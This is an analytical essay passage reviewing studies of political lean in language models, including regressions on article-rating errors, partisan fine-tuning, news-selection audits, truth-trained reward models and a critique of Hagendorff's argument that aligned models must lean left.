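Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether a model's politics predicted its mistakes in rating the political leaning of news articles. The models produced 27,638 ratings of 1,063 articles, on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The reference labels came from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines outlet ratings from three organisations.

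Three regressions, each with one data point per model, looked for a relationship:

| Questionnaire score | Labelling error it might predict | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural progressivism (SapplyValues) | Larger errors on far-right articles than on far-left ones | 0.066 |
| Economic equality and societal progress (8Values) | Placing centrist articles too far left or right | 0.24 and 0.79 |
| Economic position (Political Compass) | Size of errors on right-leaning articles | 0.86 |

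None of the associations was significant. In the one closest to significance, the more progressive models had a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles, contrary to expectation. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that the opinions a model gives in a survey and its behaviour in analytical tasks may come from different layers of the model.

The results are compatible with that idea but are weak evidence for it, mainly because the models' politics hardly differed. On the Compass economic scale, which runs from −10 to +10, every model scored between −6.5 and −0.4, and 21 of the 26 scored between −5.4 and −2.0. Such a narrow range makes it hard to detect a relationship between the models' Compass scores and any other measure.

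Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula estimates its effect:

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among models with a wide range of politics, r′ is the correlation to expect among models with a narrow range, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one. The 26 economic scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Suppose that scores for models from across the spectrum would have a standard deviation of 4 and would correlate at 0.6 with labelling errors. The expected correlation among these 26 models is then about 0.26. With 26 models, a true correlation of that size would be statistically significant in about one study in four.

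Ground News gives every article the rating of the outlet that published it, so a neutral weather report from a right-wing outlet is labelled right-wing. A model that correctly calls the report neutral is marked wrong. The error measure therefore depends partly on whether a model recognises the outlet's style, as well as on its political perception.

### Training models on partisan text

Experimenters can get around the narrow range by making models more partisan. Shangbin Feng and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of 14 language models, which Update Gamers covered in *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023). They first placed the models on a political compass, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and libertarian and Meta's LLaMA was the most right-wing and authoritarian. They then trained two older models further on news articles and Reddit posts from the left,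 centre or right, and taught the resulting versions to detect hate speech and misinformation.

Versions of the models trained on left-wing text were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning sources and worse at detecting it from left-leaning ones, while versions trained on right-wing text showed the opposite pattern. Overall accuracy changed much less, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the effect.

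This is stronger evidence for a link between politics and errors than the null result is against one, because Feng and colleagues started from the same models each time and deliberately changed their politics. But their study doesn't show that the opinions caused the errors. Left-wing news contains both left-wing opinions and many articles debunking right-wing claims, so a model trained on it could acquire the opinions and the knowledge without either producing the other. The two models were also far smaller than current chatbots, which are trained on text from every side.

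### News choices and effects on users

Schaul cites a March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab in which few Americans used AI directly to understand politics but nearly half sometimes used it for news. How a chatbot selects news may therefore affect more people than its answers about the death penalty.

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for news on 24 political and social topics, and compared the outlets they chose with those in Google News. GPT-4o-mini and Claude tilted to the right of Google News, and Gemini slightly to the left. On the Compass, however, Sakhawat and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an average economic score of −4.9, which is clearly left-wing. Anyone predicting its news choices from that score would have expected a tilt to the left.

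The two results don't strictly conflict, because their scales have different zero points. If the outlets in Google News are left of centre, a selection to their right could be balanced or even left-leaning. But the comparison shows that a questionnaire score is weak evidence about a particular behaviour when the two scales have no common reference point.

Evidence about effects on users comes mostly from chatbots that researchers have made partisan. In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. People tended to move toward the partisan chatbots' positions, even when the chatbot's side was not their own. This is a good reason to care about political lean. But because the researchers chose how partisan the chatbots would be, the study doesn't show how much a chatbot with an ordinary Compass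 score of −4 would influence its users, or whether one that scored −2 would influence them half as much.

### Training for truth

A political lean in a model's opinions could also be a by-product of making the model accurate. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using *reward models*, which score possible replies during training so that a language model learns to produce high-scoring ones.

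In the first test, three existing reward models trained on people's preferences between replies all gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. But people may prefer a reply because it is kind, clear or agreeable as well as because it is true, so this result couldn't show which of these qualities led to the higher scores.

Fulay and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on true and false statements alone. They used three sizes of base model and four datasets, which covered common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods written by AI. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further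 left.

An audit found political content in only about 2 percent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. The lean still appeared after the team removed this content, so political facts in the datasets do not fully explain it. The lean could also arise because false statements and right-leaning ones share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, the team trained a very simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets.

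The lean varied considerably by topic. Fulay and colleagues report a main effect and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives the approximate lean for that topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Lean of the truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
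| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The models' left lean was strongest on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it was reversed on the death penalty. These results count against the idea that the models leaned left because the facts more often support left-wing positions. If that were the reason, the lean should be strongest on subjects such as climate change, where one party more often disputes the scientific evidence.

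Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the political statements, may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts in ways that short word sequences don't capture. Fulay and colleagues also didn't include a comparison with reward models trained on something unrelated to truth, and they leave the question of whether other goals would produce more or less bias to future work. That comparison matters because Kamal and colleagues found that training on non-political text could shift a model's Compass scores. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can acquire or keep a left-wing lean when their training rewards only accuracy, but not that accuracy causes the lean.

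### Hagendorff's argument that aligned models must lean left

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that the left lean is unavoidable because AI companies commonly train models to be harmless and honest, as well as helpful.

The argument about harm is that training a model to follow guidelines on harmlessness will tend to make its answers progressive. The model must avoid hate speech, harassment and discrimination, and these rules reflect concern for inclusion and fairness, which progressives emphasise. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but the companies' guidelines don't require models to promote those.

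Hagendorff argues that truthful models follow the best evidence or expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so he reasons, citing Fulay and colleagues, that a truthful model will contradict the right more often. He concludes that researchers who treat this left lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment, since a model could give false or harmful positions equal weight only by being less honest or less harmless.

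Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political bias use poor methods, that there is no agreed ground truth for morality, and that a focus on harm and fairness is relatively narrow. He also concedes that current work on alignment doesn't consider the values that conservatives emphasise. This last concession weakens his claim of "inevitability", because if companies could have included other values, the lean follows from the ones they chose.

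Rozado similarly objects that political lean is not inherent in language models, because further training can move them left or right. Hagendorff could reply that a model trained to be right-wing would no longer be harmless or honest. A mainstream model with little apparent lean, such as Gemini, is a better counterexample. Google trains Gemini to avoid harm and falsehood, yet it gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Post. Presenting arguments for and against the death penalty requires no false statement and does no obvious harm.

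Another problem with the argument is that how a chatbot should behave doesn't determine which policies it should favour. A chatbot can refuse to help someone harass a neighbour without having a view on the minimum wage. Economic questions are especially hard to settle by avoiding harm, because supporters and opponents of rent control both say they are protecting tenants. On abortion, each side accuses the other of permitting serious harm. A rule against harm favours the left on such questions only if the developer already accepts the left's account of the harm. Yet the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested averaged −3.7 on economics, almost as far left as they were libertarian on social questions (−4.3).

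To support the connection, Hagendorff cites studies in which liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and others in which inequality is lower and public health is better under left-led governments. Even if these findings are sound, they describe averages, so they can't show that the left-wing answer to a particular question is more honest or less harmful.

He also makes doubtful use of Fulay and colleagues when he suggests that truthful models lean left because they acknowledge the scientific consensus on issues such as climate and public health. The team found this lean after removing political material, including examples about climate change, and it was stronger on labor unions than on climate. The Just Facts results also count against his point about honesty.

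*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the replication of the Post's test, offers several explanations for the lean, none of which makes it logically necessary. One is that developers train models especially hard to avoid bigotry. In the training text, the most recognisable bigotry often appears alongside praise for Trump and links to ordinary Republican websites, so a model trained to avoid bigotry may also learn to avoid those. Another is that companies build one model for users in many countries, whose political centre may be to the left of America's. A third is that most leading laboratories are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where left-leaning answers can seem moderate. These explanations are largely speculative, but if they are right, developers could reduce the lean without making models less honest or more harmful.

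The argument also barely covers helpfulness, the third goal. A model that helps conservatives less than it helps progressives falls short of that goal, even if its answers are honest and harmless.

Hagendorff is more persuasive about neutrality as a standard. If one party disputes a well-established fact, an honest model will disagree with that party, and a test that counts this as bias will reward dishonesty. Schaul quotes Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan as saying that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". But this is a reason to separate factual questions from questions of value, not to expect an honest model to lean left on both.

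### Accurate models that lean, and inaccurate ones that don't

Hagendorff expects an honest model to have left-wing opinions, and Fulay and colleagues found left-wing preferences in models trained only to tell true statements from false ones. On either account, a model could score far to the left on a questionnaire while making few factual errors and showing no tendency to err in the left's favour. Researchers therefore can't infer left-wing errors from a left-wing opinion score, or balanced opinions from factual accuracy.

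In NewsBench, ChatGPT and Claude had almost the same share of left-leaning neutrality failures, but Claude made far more factual errors. Claude and Grok had similar error rates, but their neutrality failures leaned in opposite directions.

The difference matters to someone choosing a chatbot. An editor who wanted help checking facts might pick Gemini because the Post found it balanced, but it did nearly as badly as ChatGPT on left-targeted questions in the Just Facts test. A teacher who wanted a chatbot to introduce both sides of a debate might reject Gemini because of those errors, although it did that task better than the other three chatbots in the Post's test.

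Errors and opinions can still lean the same way. When Forum AI asked about child-care costs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all exaggerated how unusual the United States is, for example by overstating American costs or understating costs abroad. Those mistakes would help someone arguing for more public funding. But we can't tell from one question whether the models' opinions influenced their figures or whether all three had learned from articles that made the same mistakes.

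A training experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on essays that argue for left-wing values and another on essays that argue for right-wing values, with no factual claims in either set, and then count each copy's errors on the same questions. If the copies made different errors, this would suggest that training on opinions alone can change a model's answers about facts. Researchers could also train two more copies on false statistics that favour the left or the right, with no opinions included, and then give both a questionnaire. Feng and colleagues trained on real news and Reddit posts, which contain both opinions and factual claims, so their experiment could not separate the two effects.
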